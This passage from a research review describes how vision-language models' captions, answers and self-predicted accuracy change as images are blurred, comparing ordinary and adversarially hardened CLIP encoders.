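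Malik and colleagues' captions for a photograph of a vase of flowers show a similar mixture under glass blur. With the FARE encoder, the caption changed from "A table with a vase of flowers on it" at level 1 to "A table with a vase on it" at level 2, which is less detailed but still true. The later captions added new details: "A view of a room with a window" at level 3, a window with a view of trees at level 4, and a window with the reflection of a person at level 5. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the caption mentioned the flowers until level 3 and after that described only a room with a table and chairs.

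Hardening the encoder against attacks didn't protect captions from most kinds of blur. Between the mildest and the strongest defocus blur, the COCO score fell by 26.6% with ordinary CLIP, 47.5% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 61.4% with FARE. Ordinary CLIP also lost the least under motion and zoom blur. The exception was glass blur, where ordinary CLIP lost 58.9% and AdvXLCLIP-L lost 51.8%.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied increasing Gaussian blur to pictures from twelve tests. Three open models often gave the same answers as before, even after object outlines had become indistinguishable. Their answers didn't consistently indicate that the pictures were unreadable. The strongest blur lowered accuracy by an average of 12.4 percentage points for LLaVA-7B and 28.4 for Qwen-7B. As in the multiple-choice tests, LLaVA-7B's smaller loss may only mean that its answers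 depend little on the picture.

A model could give more general answers when it predicts that its specific ones will be wrong, but current models predict this badly. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) showed 25 open models example questions with blurred pictures and asked how accurate they would be. Nearly all predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, but 23 overestimated the drop. They often predicted zero accuracy, when their accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the level of guessing. For nearly every model, the average drop among the other models was closer to its actual drop than its own prediction was. A system that relied on such predictions would switch from "cat" to "animal" too early and give up many correct specific answers.
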